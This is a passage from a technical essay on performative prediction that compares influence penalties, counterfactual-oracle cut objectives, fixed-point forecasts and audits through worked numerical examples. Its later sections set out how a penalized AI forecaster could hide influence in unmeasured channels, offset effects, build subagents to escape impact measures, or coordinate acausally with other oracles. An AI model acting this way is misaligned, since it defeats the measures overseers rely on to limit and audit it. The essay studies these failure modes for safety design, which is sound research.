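A penalty's advantage over cutting also depends on measuring the right thing. A forecast that one film will be a hit may take screens away from another, and a penalty based only on the first film's chances will not count the loss to the second. In the recommender simulation, a penalty on changes in the mix of users would not have counted the drift in each user's interests. A penalty on that drift, measured against a baseline of random recommendations, would ignore any drift that random recommendations cause. Farquhar and colleagues did not include a penalized recommender, so their experiment does not show how much a penalty would have reduced the drift or the recommender's accuracy.

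Mutual information, which can defeat a cut, can make a penalty easier to apply. A game designer who cannot observe players' opinions of the mace could penalize the system for teaching players more about maces than an ordinary match would. Because players' skill with the mace and their opinion of it change together, this penalty would discourage the system from inflating their opinion until it found a way to do so without teaching the skill.

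## What each approach costs in accuracy and usefulness

The film is an easy case because its honest forecast has no influence and satisfies both remedies. Many questions have no such forecast, and using either remedy then means losing something readers may want.

### A road that drivers avoid

Take an invented road with a 0.6 chance of congestion if nobody publishes a forecast. Drivers stay away when they expect a jam, so a published forecast of p makes the chance

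f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes 0.6, enough drivers change their route to lower the chance to 0.5. The fixed point is about 0.533. The expected Brier loss is

0.8 − 2.1p + 2p²

This is lowest at a forecast of 0.525, which is almost accurate. Drivers' reactions counteract any attempt to make congestion certain, so this forecaster gains very little by steering the outcome.

Adding a squared penalty on the change from 0.6 moves the best forecast to

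p = (2.1 + 0.2λ) / (4 + 0.5λ)

| Objective | Published forecast | Chance of congestion afterwards | Error of the forecast | Change from 0.6 | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.249 |
| Fixed point | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.249 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Penalty, λ = 20 | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.146 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
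| Penalty, λ → ∞ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cut objective | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

A heavy penalty pulls the forecast toward 0.4, which the forecaster does not believe, only because publishing that number leaves traffic unchanged. Drivers who see no forecast already behave as if they had read 0.4, which underestimates the congestion, so the penalty rewards the forecaster for repeating their mistaken assumption.

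The cinemas, by contrast, already behaved as if they had read a forecast of 0.6, which was correct, so they learned nothing new from the honest forecast. An influence penalty reduces accuracy most where readers have the most to learn.

The absolute-value penalty made honesty optimal for the film, but here it does worse than the squared penalty. At any weight of 1 or more, the best forecast is exactly 0.4.

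The cut forecast is also wrong by 0.1 after publication. It gives the chance the event would have if nobody saw the forecast, so its error always equals the amount by which publishing it changes that chance.

If we look only at influence and accuracy after publication, the cut forecast has more influence than it needs. A forecast of 0.45 has the same expected loss and changes the chance of congestion by only 0.025. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that an agent should perhaps avoid any action when another would achieve as much with less impact, and the cut forecast fails that test. But 0.45 doesn't equal the chance of congestion, whether or not that forecast is published.

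### Setting the penalty weight

The same penalty weight rarely suits two different questions. With a squared penalty and λ = 10, the film forecaster is nearly honest, but the road forecast is 0.456 when the true chance is 0.572. At λ = 1, the road forecast is off by only about 0.03, but the film forecaster still says the film is certain to be a hit.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the weight also converts units. If a designer measures the road's shift in percentage points instead of probabilities, the squared shift becomes 10,000 times as large, and a weight of 20 has to become 0.002. The weight must also grow with what the forecaster stands to gain. If a client pays ten times as much for accuracy, the penalty needs ten times the weight to have the same effect.

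Lindner and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Turner and colleagues that λ roughly reflects how wrong the designer thinks the original reward might be. By that rule, the film case needs a large penalty and the road case needs almost none, because the ordinary loss already leads to a nearly accurate forecast for the road. But a designer must know how people respond to the forecast to tell the two cases apart.

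Armstrong and Levinstein consider setting the penalty's weight by trial and error instead, starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They think this is unsafe because the designer might take a million small steps without seeing any change, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. There may not even be a useful range, since people may report and discuss the fact that the AI did anything at all, which is already an impact.

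In the film example, the absolute-value penalty produces such a jump at a weight of 0.5. A designer who lowers the weight gets no warning before the forecaster switches to false certainty. Raising the weight from zero instead lets the forecaster steer audiences throughout the early tests. Under the squared penalty, the road forecast falls gradually as the weight rises, losing accuracy throughout with no sudden switch.

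A designer could replace the penalty weight with a hard limit, such as a rule that a forecast may change the chance of an event by at most 0.05. *Position* (2025) argues for replacing penalties with limits in neural network training generally. A penalty weight determines which problem the training solves, while the settings of a method that enforces a limit affect only how well it solves the problem the designer stated. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers tried weights across six orders of magnitude, and none met a 70% target exactly. Of the weights that satisfied the constraint, the one that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted the weight during training.

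With a limit of 0.05, the road forecaster publishes 0.5 and the film forecaster publishes 0.6625. Squared penalties would need a weight of 2 for the road and about 2.9 for the film to produce the same results, so the limit is easier to state and to apply across questions. But it does not restore honesty, since the film forecaster uses the full 0.05 it is allowed, and a limit of zero makes the road forecaster publish 0.4 again.

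Neither a weight nor a limit can correct a measure of influence that counts the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A high weight on the penalty leaves the plant idle, but the plant may release toxic waste if the weight is low. Similarly, a penalty on the road's chance of congestion does not distinguish drivers who leave an hour later from drivers who divert past a school.

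Armstrong and Levinstein also look for ways to get useful work out of a penalized AI. One is to exempt the content of its messages from the penalty. They warn that the message can still be dangerous. For a forecaster, the exemption would also leave nothing to penalize. Another is to change the baseline so that a person or a simpler program writes the message when the AI is off. The AI then has a reason to imitate this stand-in. If the stand-in for the road would publish 0.55, a heavily penalized forecaster publishes 0.55 too. It gets much closer to the truth than 0.4 only by matching the stand-in's forecast.

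### Choosing the world without a forecast

The cut objective has no weight to set, but its designer must decide what "no forecast" means. A city that has never had traffic forecasts differs from one where the usual forecast is missing today. Lindner and colleagues make this distinction for AI systems in general, noting that an inactive system can have effects just by being present.

Suppose drivers who find no forecast act on the last one they saw. If that was 0.6, the chance of congestion on the withheld day is 0.5, and a forecaster trained on such days learns to publish 0.5. The chance of congestion is then 0.55 on the next withheld day and 0.525 on the one after that, and the forecasts settle at the fixed point of 0.533. The designer wanted the chance of congestion on a road without forecasts, but the forecaster has learned the chance on a road where drivers still rely on them.

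Drivers might also take silence as good news, especially if the service usually warns them of jams. Days when it withholds a forecast would then be worse than days in a city with no forecasts. Doing nothing is not always a neutral or safe default. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash.

The designer also has to decide how often to withhold the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0.6, withholding on 100 days out of 1,000 causes about ten extra jams, because the chance of a jam stays at 0.6 on those days instead of dropping to 0.5. Withholding on ten days causes about one extra jam, but ten scored days may be too few to learn from. The designer must withhold the forecast from all drivers on those days, since hiding it from a few would barely change the traffic. A hospital could withhold predictions one patient at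 a time, but each of those patients might miss a treatment that the prediction would have prompted.

### Predicting what each decision would lead to

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that readers need a different kind of counterfactual, a prediction of what would happen under each available decision. They study predictions that officials use to allocate public goods, such as hospital beds or places in job training.

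In one of their cases, a model from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending patients with both conditions directly to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who trusted the low estimate might send such patients home.

The cut objective would make this mistake. If nobody reads the prediction, doctors treat asthmatics as they always have, so the unshown outcome is a low risk of death. To compare the other objectives, suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 5% in intensive care and 20% at home. Suppose also that doctors admit every asthmatic when they have no prediction, and that when they have one, the percentage they admit is five times the published risk, reaching 100% when the published risk is 20%.

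| Objective | Published risk | Share admitted | Risk of death afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut objective | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| Fixed point | 11.4% | 57% | 11.4% |
| Ordinary loss, with or without an influence penalty | 20% | 100% | 5% |

The fixed point is accurate because it leaves doctors unsure enough to send many patients home, where more of them die. Zezulka and Genin object to self-consistent forecasts because the goal becomes making the forecast come true, regardless of whether the outcome is good.

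The ordinary loss gives the best result here by luck. It favors 20% because deaths are easier to predict when they are rare. A penalty favors the same number because it keeps existing care in place, which helps only if that care is good. But in an earlier study of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that unemployed people at high risk of staying unemployed had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit most. A penalty that used past practice as its baseline would discourage forecasts that would correct this pattern.

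Zezulka and Genin would tell the doctor both risks, 5% if the patient is admitted and 20% if sent home. "This patient is low risk" could mean low risk whatever the doctor does, or low risk if the doctor acts as usual. A forecast of what would happen if the doctor didn't see it has the second meaning, and they note that a doctor may fairly ask what "as usual" means.

They also criticize choosing forecasts for their consequences. In an invented example, modelers want more unemployed women in Graz to get training. Caseworkers there favor people at moderate risk, so the modelers label more women as moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice the shift in the figures, begin to distrust them, and reserve places for people labeled low risk, who are more often men. The attempt to steer the caseworkers has changed how they respond, leaving the modelers further from their goal.

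Their second objection is that such forecasts assume someone has already settled the goal. Officials who disagree about whom to help cannot use figures based on one side's goal. If they have a prediction for each possible decision, they can check a policy against each other's aims. The Swiss study found that giving training to the people at highest risk narrowed the employment gap between men and women without raising overall unemployment, so officials concerned with need and those concerned with efficiency could both accept it.

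Both objections concern deliberate steering toward a social goal, but the first also applies to the forecast of 0.4 for the road under a heavy influence penalty, because the forecaster chooses that number for its effect. Drivers may notice that jams follow such forecasts 60% of the time and start to read 0.4 as 0.6. They would then avoid the road, so the forecast would begin to affect traffic.

The recommended predictions affect which decision people make, but they must not affect what happens after that decision. Zezulka and Genin admit that this condition can fail. Doctors might become careless with a patient predicted to do well in hospital, or a patient might overhear a grim prediction and respond less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin consider such effects small if the people who decide on the treatment are not the ones who deliver it, and if the predictions are communicated with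 care.

Boeken and colleagues generalize this condition. A forecast conditional on some factor always has a correct answer if the forecast can affect the outcome only through that factor and nothing else influences both the factor and the outcome. Their example is the global temperature projections that the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, makes for different pollution scenarios. In the stylized Covid-19 case, the correct forecast is that there will be an outbreak if people don't distance and none if they do.

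*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) shows how to use data from randomly assigned decisions to train a "performative omnipredictor", which estimates each person's chance of an outcome under each decision. An official can use it to find a near-optimal decision rule for any of a large set of goals, including accurate forecasting and steering people toward a good outcome, without training a new model for each goal. The drawback is that random assignment gives some people a decision that nobody chose for their benefit.

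### Forecasts that hold after publication

A doctor can choose between two numbers because the doctor decides whether to admit the patient, but a driver doesn't control how many other people take the road. Telling the driver that congestion is likely if most drivers come and unlikely if many stay away doesn't help much, because the driver wants to know the chance of a jam now that everyone has seen the forecast.

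A single driver who knows how the others react to the cut forecast of 0.6 can correct it to 0.5 and gain from doing so. But if the forecaster publishes 0.5 and drivers respond to that instead, the chance becomes 0.55 and the correction is wrong. Only a forecast of 0.533 stays correct after drivers respond to it.

Oesterheld and colleagues defend fixed points as a standard of honesty because readers cannot conclude anything from a forecast if the true chance after publication may be far from the published one. Much of the research on performative prediction has a similar aim, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe as finding models that work well on the data those models bring about.

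Economists argued for decades over whether a public forecast can influence events and still be right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that some such forecasts exist. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can find them efficiently, even if people's reactions change abruptly at some threshold. The forecaster may have to choose at random between forecasts, which are guaranteed to match the outcomes on average, including within groups of people specified in advance.

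This guarantee can be nearly useless, as the stylized Covid-19 example shows. A forecaster could toss a coin each season to decide whether to publish an outbreak probability of exactly one-half or slightly more. Officials would impose distancing only after the higher forecast, so outbreaks would happen half the time. The forecasts would match the outcomes on average, but officials would in effect be setting policy by coin toss.

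Perdomo gives a similar example, in which an event's chance after a forecast of p is p + 0.01 if p is at most one-half and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Choosing randomly between a forecast of one-half and one just above it matches the outcomes but has a Brier loss of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events, not merely match them. People worried about steering would draw the opposite lesson, because the forecaster gets the lower loss by making the event nearly certain to happen or not to happen, and gets the higher loss by leaving it open.

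### Warnings

Some forecasts are meant to change what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) considers a simple medical setting in which doctors treat patients whose predicted outcome is good enough. It proves that if a model fits past data perfectly and its predictions still match the outcomes after doctors start using it, then either the doctors treat patients as they did before, or they changed the treatment only where it makes no difference. A hospital that demands accuracy both before and after deployment is therefore asking for a model that has no effect on its patients, which rules out useful warnings.

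A road authority that wants less congestion benefits from the cut forecast's influence. Publishing 0.6 lowers the chance of a jam to 0.5, while the forecaster with a penalty weight of 20 leaves it at 0.58. A forecast of 1 would lower it further, to 0.3, but the cut objective doesn't reward exaggeration. The authority gets the effect of an honest warning, as long as drivers understand what the 0.6 refers to. If they expect it to be the chance after publication, they will find that jams happen only half the time and may start ignoring the forecasts.

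A forecaster can reduce this conflict by predicting less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only over periods so short that new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers. Such forecasts can be accurate whether or not they are published, but they arrive too late for officials to prevent what they predict.

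## Hiding influence or moving it to unmeasured channels

An influence penalty depends on a measurement of influence, so a forecaster trained under the penalty gains by lowering that measurement. It can do this by having less influence, by influencing people through channels the designer does not measure, or by making its influence through a measured channel look smaller than it is.

### Two channels, one of them measured

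Suppose the film forecaster publishes a written commentary next to its number. The number affects how many screens cinemas book, which the designer records. The commentary affects how people talk about the film, which nobody records. Let m be the influence through the number, n the influence through the commentary, and t = m + n the total, in invented units. The forecaster gains

t − t²/2

from its influence, so the gain peaks at t = 1. Swaying people through the commentary costs it n²/2, perhaps because a persuasive commentary takes effort to write.

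Without a penalty, the forecaster uses only the number, which costs nothing. Now the designer adds a penalty of 9m²/2, and the forecaster maximizes

t − t²/2 − n²/2 − 9m²/2

At the optimum, slightly more influence through either channel would gain as much as it loses. The gain per unit of added influence is 1 − t, and the loss is n for the commentary and 9m for the number. So n = 9m, which gives m = 1/19 and n = 9/19.

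| Objective | Measured influence m | Unmeasured influence n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty of 9m²/2 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Penalty of 18m²/2 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 9t²/2 on both channels | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cut through the number only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first penalty, influence falls by 95% in the designer's records, but total influence falls by only 47%. If influence through the commentary does more than twice as much harm per unit as the recorded influence, the penalty has made things worse. Doubling the penalty's weight barely changes total influence, and no weight can bring that total below 0.5.

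Setting the weight better would not help. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. In this example, such a method could bring m down to any target, but the forecaster would still shift its influence to the commentary.

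Cutting only the path through the number leaves the same gap, because the forecaster can still influence the outcome through its commentary. It had no reason to do so before the cut, but afterward it uses the commentary as much as it would under an infinitely heavy penalty on m.

The two approaches differ when a forecaster can disguise influence along a path that the designer has covered. Suppose there is no commentary and the forecaster can hide h of its influence through the number, so the recorded influence is m − h, but doing so worsens its objective by h²/2. Under the penalty, this is the same problem as before with h in place of n, and the forecaster has a true influence of 0.53 and hides 0.47 of it. Under the cut, hiding influence only worsens the objective, so the forecaster hides none. Information shared between variables can still defeat a cut that relies on a learned model, as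 in the mace example, but the forecaster gains nothing by hiding its influence.

An average can also hide influence. Suppose half the films a forecaster predicts have a 0.7 chance of being a hit and the other half have a 0.3 chance, and its forecasts push these chances to 0.8 and 0.2. The overall hit rate is still one-half, so a designer who compares hit rates with and without publication finds no influence. But the Brier loss rewards this change, because the uncertainty term falls from 0.21 to 0.16 for every film. The designer has to compare hit rates within each group to detect it.

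### Undoing an effect before anyone measures it

Offsetting is the best-known way, in research on impact measures, to lower the measured effect without avoiding the effect itself. Suppose a forecast raises the chance of a bank run from 0.1 to 0.4, and a correction the next day brings it back to 0.1. If the designer measures influence only after the correction, by comparing this chance with what it would have been without forecasts, the result is zero. But the forecaster keeps whatever it gained before the correction, such as a better score on a question about the first day's share prices.

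The stepwise baseline counts 0.3 for the first forecast. If the penalty covers changes in both directions, the baseline counts another 0.3 for the correction, because the alarm would have continued without it. A forecaster that has made an honest mistake then scores better by leaving it uncorrected.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline that simulates later effects penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. They conclude that designers want an agent to offset side effects of the steps it takes toward a goal, but not the results the task was meant to achieve. The baselines they reviewed in 2021 either allowed or discouraged both kinds of offsetting, and they called offsetting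 an unsolved problem.

One proposed solution keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harms, and that it gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Many tasks, including forecasting, also have no moment of completion. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to separate the results of reaching a goal from everything else, but leave open how to do this for tasks without a single goal.

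Comparing the bank's chances every day with what they would have been without forecasts would reward the correction. It would also reward the forecaster for undoing a helpful warning, as in the earlier example of the pupil.

The simulations also have gaps. Krakovna and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues compare the two simulated futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues' formula counts all later moments but gives distant ones less weight. Both methods assume that the agent does nothing after the action being judged. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump as if the agent could not prepare for the landing. Under this assumption, a forecaster that plans to publish a warning today and advice tomorrow would incur a penalty for the panic that the warning would cause by itself.

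### People's reactions

A penalty can also lead a system to prevent changes that people would have caused, a problem researchers call clinginess. The inaction baseline solves this in simple cases such as the sushi belt. But people react to what a system does, and the designer has to decide whether their reactions count as the system's influence.

If an influence penalty does not count effects that come through people's actions, a system can have any effect without penalty by getting people to carry it out. For a forecaster, this would leave almost nothing to penalize, because a forecast affects the world through its readers. If the penalty does count these effects, the forecaster scores better when readers react less. A hospital's forecaster could lower its penalty by wording a correct warning so dully that no doctor acts on it.

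A forecaster can weaken people's reactions just by telling them less. By most measures that looks like inaction, so the penalty may not discourage it. The penalty may still discourage an agent from physically restraining people, because preventing people from acting freely is itself a large effect.

### Acting through another system

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how impact measures that depend on the agent's own abilities can fail. In a small gridworld, an agent under attainable utility preservation builds a second agent that it does not fully control. The second agent can then do things that the first would have been penalized for, while the first agent's measured abilities stay the same.

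The stepwise baseline makes this easier. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and* (2025) uses that baseline partly because it guarantees an agent no penalty for doing nothing. Once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing forever and incur no further penalty. Only the act of building the second agent could be penalized, and the post describes a way to build it without changing the measure. Simulating later effects restricts the second agent only if the first agent behaves in the simulation as it does in reality.

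The inaction baseline does somewhat better. The second agent can gain the power to change what the penalty tracks, but it still has to avoid changing it. According to a companion post, *Subagents and impact measures*, a second agent lets the first become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. The demonstrations use very few auxiliary goals, and each additional goal puts more conditions on the second agent. A capable agent could plausibly meet all of them, but nobody has tested this in a realistic setting.

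A penalty on changes in the film's chances avoids this problem, because it counts a change whichever system produces it. But it is hard to decide which forecast the change should be attributed to. Suppose other services copy a forecast of 1 and keep repeating it. If the original forecaster says nothing the following week, the stepwise measure for that week is zero, even though cinemas still see the copies and the film's chance of success stays at 0.92. The first week's penalty covers the copies only if the designer's simulation included them.

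### Auditing the forecaster

Instead of measuring a forecast's influence, someone could check whether the forecaster reported what it believed. Alan Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this as an audit. An expert knows that an event has a chance p but may publish some other figure, p̂. The event's chance then drifts toward the forecast and becomes

αp̂ + (1 − α)p

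where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the drift. The probability that an audit catches a misreport grows with the distance between p̂ and p, and the expert pays a fine c if it does.

Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, no fine is large enough to make honesty the best strategy for an uncertain event, unless p is exactly one-half. As with a squared influence penalty, the smallest deviations cost almost nothing, here because a tiny misreport almost never fails an audit. If the expert's score is the negative of the Brier loss and an audit catches a misreport with probability (p̂ − p)², the best forecast under a large enough fine is

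p̂ = p + α(2p − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4α)

unless this is above 1 or below 0, in which case the expert claims certainty. The film fits this model with α = 0.8 and p = 0.6. A fine of 1 gives a best forecast of 0.8, a fine of 10 gives about 0.609, and a fine of 100 about 0.601.

In Chan's second model, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. The expert then gains by understating the favorite's chances. Chan also compared three common scoring rules numerically and found that none produced the most honest forecasts in every case, so choosing between them is hard without knowing how people will react.

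Paying the expert a flat fee while keeping the audits makes honesty optimal. The expert no longer gains from making events predictable, so the only remaining incentive is to avoid the fine.

Flat pay also removes the forecaster's reason to hide misreports. The chance of detection is fixed in Chan's model, but suppose the film forecaster could halve it. Under the Brier loss, a fine of 2 would then work like a fine of 1, and the best forecast would rise from about 0.657 to 0.8. Under flat pay, the best forecast would still be 0.6, and the forecaster would gain nothing from making misreports harder to detect.

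Chan acknowledges that the audit assumes someone knows p, even though a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. The model also assumes the expert already knows p, and a flat fee gives an expert no reason to work to learn it. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

### Effects on later questions

Fully cutting an answer's influence on its question's outcome, like giving a flat reward, removes the gain from steering that outcome. But withholding the scored answers prevents only those answers from having an effect. Published answers are not scored, but they can change the questions the forecaster faces later.

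Suppose the film forecaster will be asked tomorrow about the film's sequel. The sequel has a 0.6 chance of being a hit if nobody reads today's forecast, and this chance rises by half of any exaggeration in a published forecast. Each day, the forecaster's answer has a one-in-ten chance of being withheld. If x is the exaggeration in today's forecast, the part of the two-day expected loss that depends on x is proportional to

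x² − 0.9(0.1x + 0.25x²)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong today, and the rest is the benefit of an easier question tomorrow. A forecaster that optimizes the sum of today's and tomorrow's scores publishes about 0.66 today instead of 0.6.

The standard reply is to score each episode alone, as *Contest* requires. The forecaster then counts only the x² and publishes 0.6. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a related safeguard in which the predictor may reason about the consequences of its predictions, but those consequences must never be used as a training signal. This also rules out choosing between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after deployment.

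It is less certain whether training will produce a forecaster that cares only about the current episode. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a user called Ofer described a training method that looks at one episode at a time, keeping the model if it succeeds and replacing it with a random one if it fails. Models that keep succeeding survive longest, including any that make later episodes easier for themselves.

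Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should not have this problem, because it moves away from any setting that worsens the current score for the sake of later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary methods. Paul Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to optimize performance within each episode, at least roughly. But Evan Hubinger argued that even if training doesn't reward concern for later episodes, systems that have it may be simpler or easier for training to find, especially when the boundary between episodes is unclear. They did not settle whether a system would learn this concern without being rewarded for it.

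### Coordination between forecasters

Copies of a forecaster can still coordinate when each episode is scored alone. Suppose two copies cover two films, and exaggerating one film's prospects in a published forecast raises the other film's chance by half as much. Both films start at 0.6, and again one forecast in ten stays hidden. If each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, both publish 0.6. But if both forecast a certain hit, each copy's expected loss when its own forecast is hidden falls from 0.24 to 0.22.

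The copies can do this without communicating. Each might reason that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice, so choosing 1 means both choose 1. Researchers call this acausal reasoning because neither choice causes the other. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, warn that it can undo the protection of scoring episodes separately. They hope training will produce forecasters that do not reason this way, but a forecaster that does could behave exactly like one that doesn't throughout training.

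*hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that two counterfactual oracles could be enough for a much worse outcome, in which each might write an answer that helps bring about a powerful AI that would give the other a perfect score. The post adds that this depends on how the oracles make decisions and what precautions people take. One commenter suggested that each oracle assume its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs, including in another oracle's simulation of it, so that the other oracle would have nobody to coordinate with. The commenter conceded that it may be hard to specify formally what counts as running the algorithm.

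Several forecasters can also undermine the cut without acting strategically. Suppose two of them predict the profit of the company that makes 6 without a forecast. Each is scored as if its own forecast were hidden but the other's were not. If one publishes 6, the other should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, and the forecasts keep rising toward 10.5, the fixed point that the cut was supposed to avoid. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind both asking counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices.

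The two forecasters could share one random draw, so that people withhold both answers or neither, but competing companies would have to agree to this. People could instead ask what would happen if no forecasters existed. Hudson and Treutlein object that people in that world would want to build one. If building one were impossible, the world would be so different from ours that some of the answers would be of little use, and nobody could check them against a real episode.

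### Working out a hidden answer

People can also weaken the cut by working out what a withheld forecast was. Hudson and Treutlein expect users who get no answer to ask the same question again in different words. A related question may be enough, since users can infer a lot about the film's chance of being a hit from a forecast of its ticket sales.

Suppose cinemas work out the hidden forecast in a share r of withheld episodes and react as if the forecaster had published it. With x again the distance from 0.6, the expected loss in withheld episodes is

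0.24 − 0.16rx + (1 − 1.6r)x²

| Share of hidden forecasts that cinemas work out | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 25% | 0.633 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 56% or more | 1 |

A few leaks hardly matter, but the distortion grows quickly as they become common.

A commenter on *Contest* suggested a strict precaution for oracles whose prediction periods overlap. Whenever people withheld an answer about the next N days, they would stop using all oracles for N days, and insurance would compensate the clients. This would also prevent people from asking again. But suppose a forecaster answers one question a week, each about an event 90 days away. If people withhold one answer in ten, the service is closed more than half the time. If they withhold one in a hundred, it is closed only about a tenth of the time, but the forecaster gets a scored answer to learn from about once every two years.

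## What each approach requires us to estimate

Withheld forecasts are usually scarce, and the cut objective can do far more with them than an influence penalty can.

For a forecaster that only publishes predictions, the cut objective depends on one unknown, the chance q₀ of the event if nobody sees the forecast. Whenever a forecast is withheld, the designer can use the outcome to score every forecast the system might have made, because the outcome would have been the same whichever one it made.

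To penalize influence, we have to estimate the baseline q₀ and also the response function f(p) for every forecast the system might publish. Each outcome is evidence only about the effect of the forecast that people read. If the film forecaster always publishes 0.6, nobody learns what effect a forecast of 1 would have. To find out, someone has to publish false forecasts for some films. If the response is a straight line, two different forecasts are enough to estimate it. But in the stylized Covid-19 example, officials change their behavior abruptly at one-half, so a straight line would not fit the response.

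### Ten thousand films

Suppose a forecaster covers 10,000 films, each with a 0.6 chance of being a hit if nobody reads a forecast. It withholds 1% of its forecasts. The hit rate among those 100 films estimates q₀ with a standard error of √(0.24/100), or about 0.049.

Sampling error in the hit rate has little effect on the expected loss of a forecaster with the cut objective. If the forecaster publishes the hit rate it observed, its expected loss rises by the square of the standard error, from 0.24 to 0.2424, an increase of 1%.

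Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.6625 for the other 9,900 films, which raises their chance of success to 0.65. The true influence is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. A designer who subtracts one hit rate from the other and squares the result gets about 0.0049 on average, nearly double the true value, because squaring makes random errors in both directions positive. A forecast with no influence would still incur a penalty of about 0.0024.

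| Forecasts withheld, out of 10,000 | Average estimate of the squared influence (true value 0.0025) | Chance that a standard test detects the influence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0049 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.0030 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.0028 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.0026 | over 99% |

Noise can affect which forecast is best because it adds more to the penalty for forecasts that the system has rarely published. With 100 withheld films, a forecast published for only 100 others incurs a penalty about 0.0024 higher than one published for thousands. The forecaster therefore gains by repeating numbers it has published often.

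The designer can remove the bias by subtracting the estimated sampling variance. With 100 withheld films, the corrected estimate averages 0.0025, but its standard deviation is about 0.006. The estimate is negative almost half the time, and a negative estimate would turn the penalty into a reward.

Published cases can help evaluate a forecaster under the cut objective too. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, consider models that predict patients' outcomes without treatment. In a randomized trial, the untreated group gives an unbiased measure of a model's accuracy, but a noisy one if the group is small. Their method adds two estimates from the treated group. One weights treated patients by their estimated chance of having the outcome without treatment. The other corrects their actual outcomes for the estimated effect of treatment.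 In tests on simulated and real data, the combined method chose the better model more reliably than the untreated group alone. But for a forecaster, correcting for the effect of publication would require an estimate of how people respond to forecasts, which the cut objective otherwise doesn't need.

Some organizations already record predictions without acting on them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials allocated rental assistance as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. With a sample of 100, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. The test also meant that 17 people went without help they would have received if officials had used the list.

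Even a large sample can mislead if it differs from the people who will later see the predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn about all potential users of an app from its existing users when both groups react to its predictions. In the paper's worst case, the existing users fulfill the predictions and the wider population defies them. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Withheld episodes reduce this problem because nobody in them reacts to the prediction being scored.

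### Testing for influence

Before measuring how much predictions influence outcomes, a designer may want to know whether they do at all. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing this before training a model, by assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and comparing the outcomes in the two groups. Random assignment is necessary because an ordinary model predicts "yes" for cases that were already more likely to have that outcome, so the groups would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

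They estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the event's chances after the two predictions, and 3.841 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. For chances of 0.6 and 0.65, N is about 720. But this is the size at which a typical result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would still miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, each group needs about 1,470 cases. An effect half as large needs roughly four times as many.

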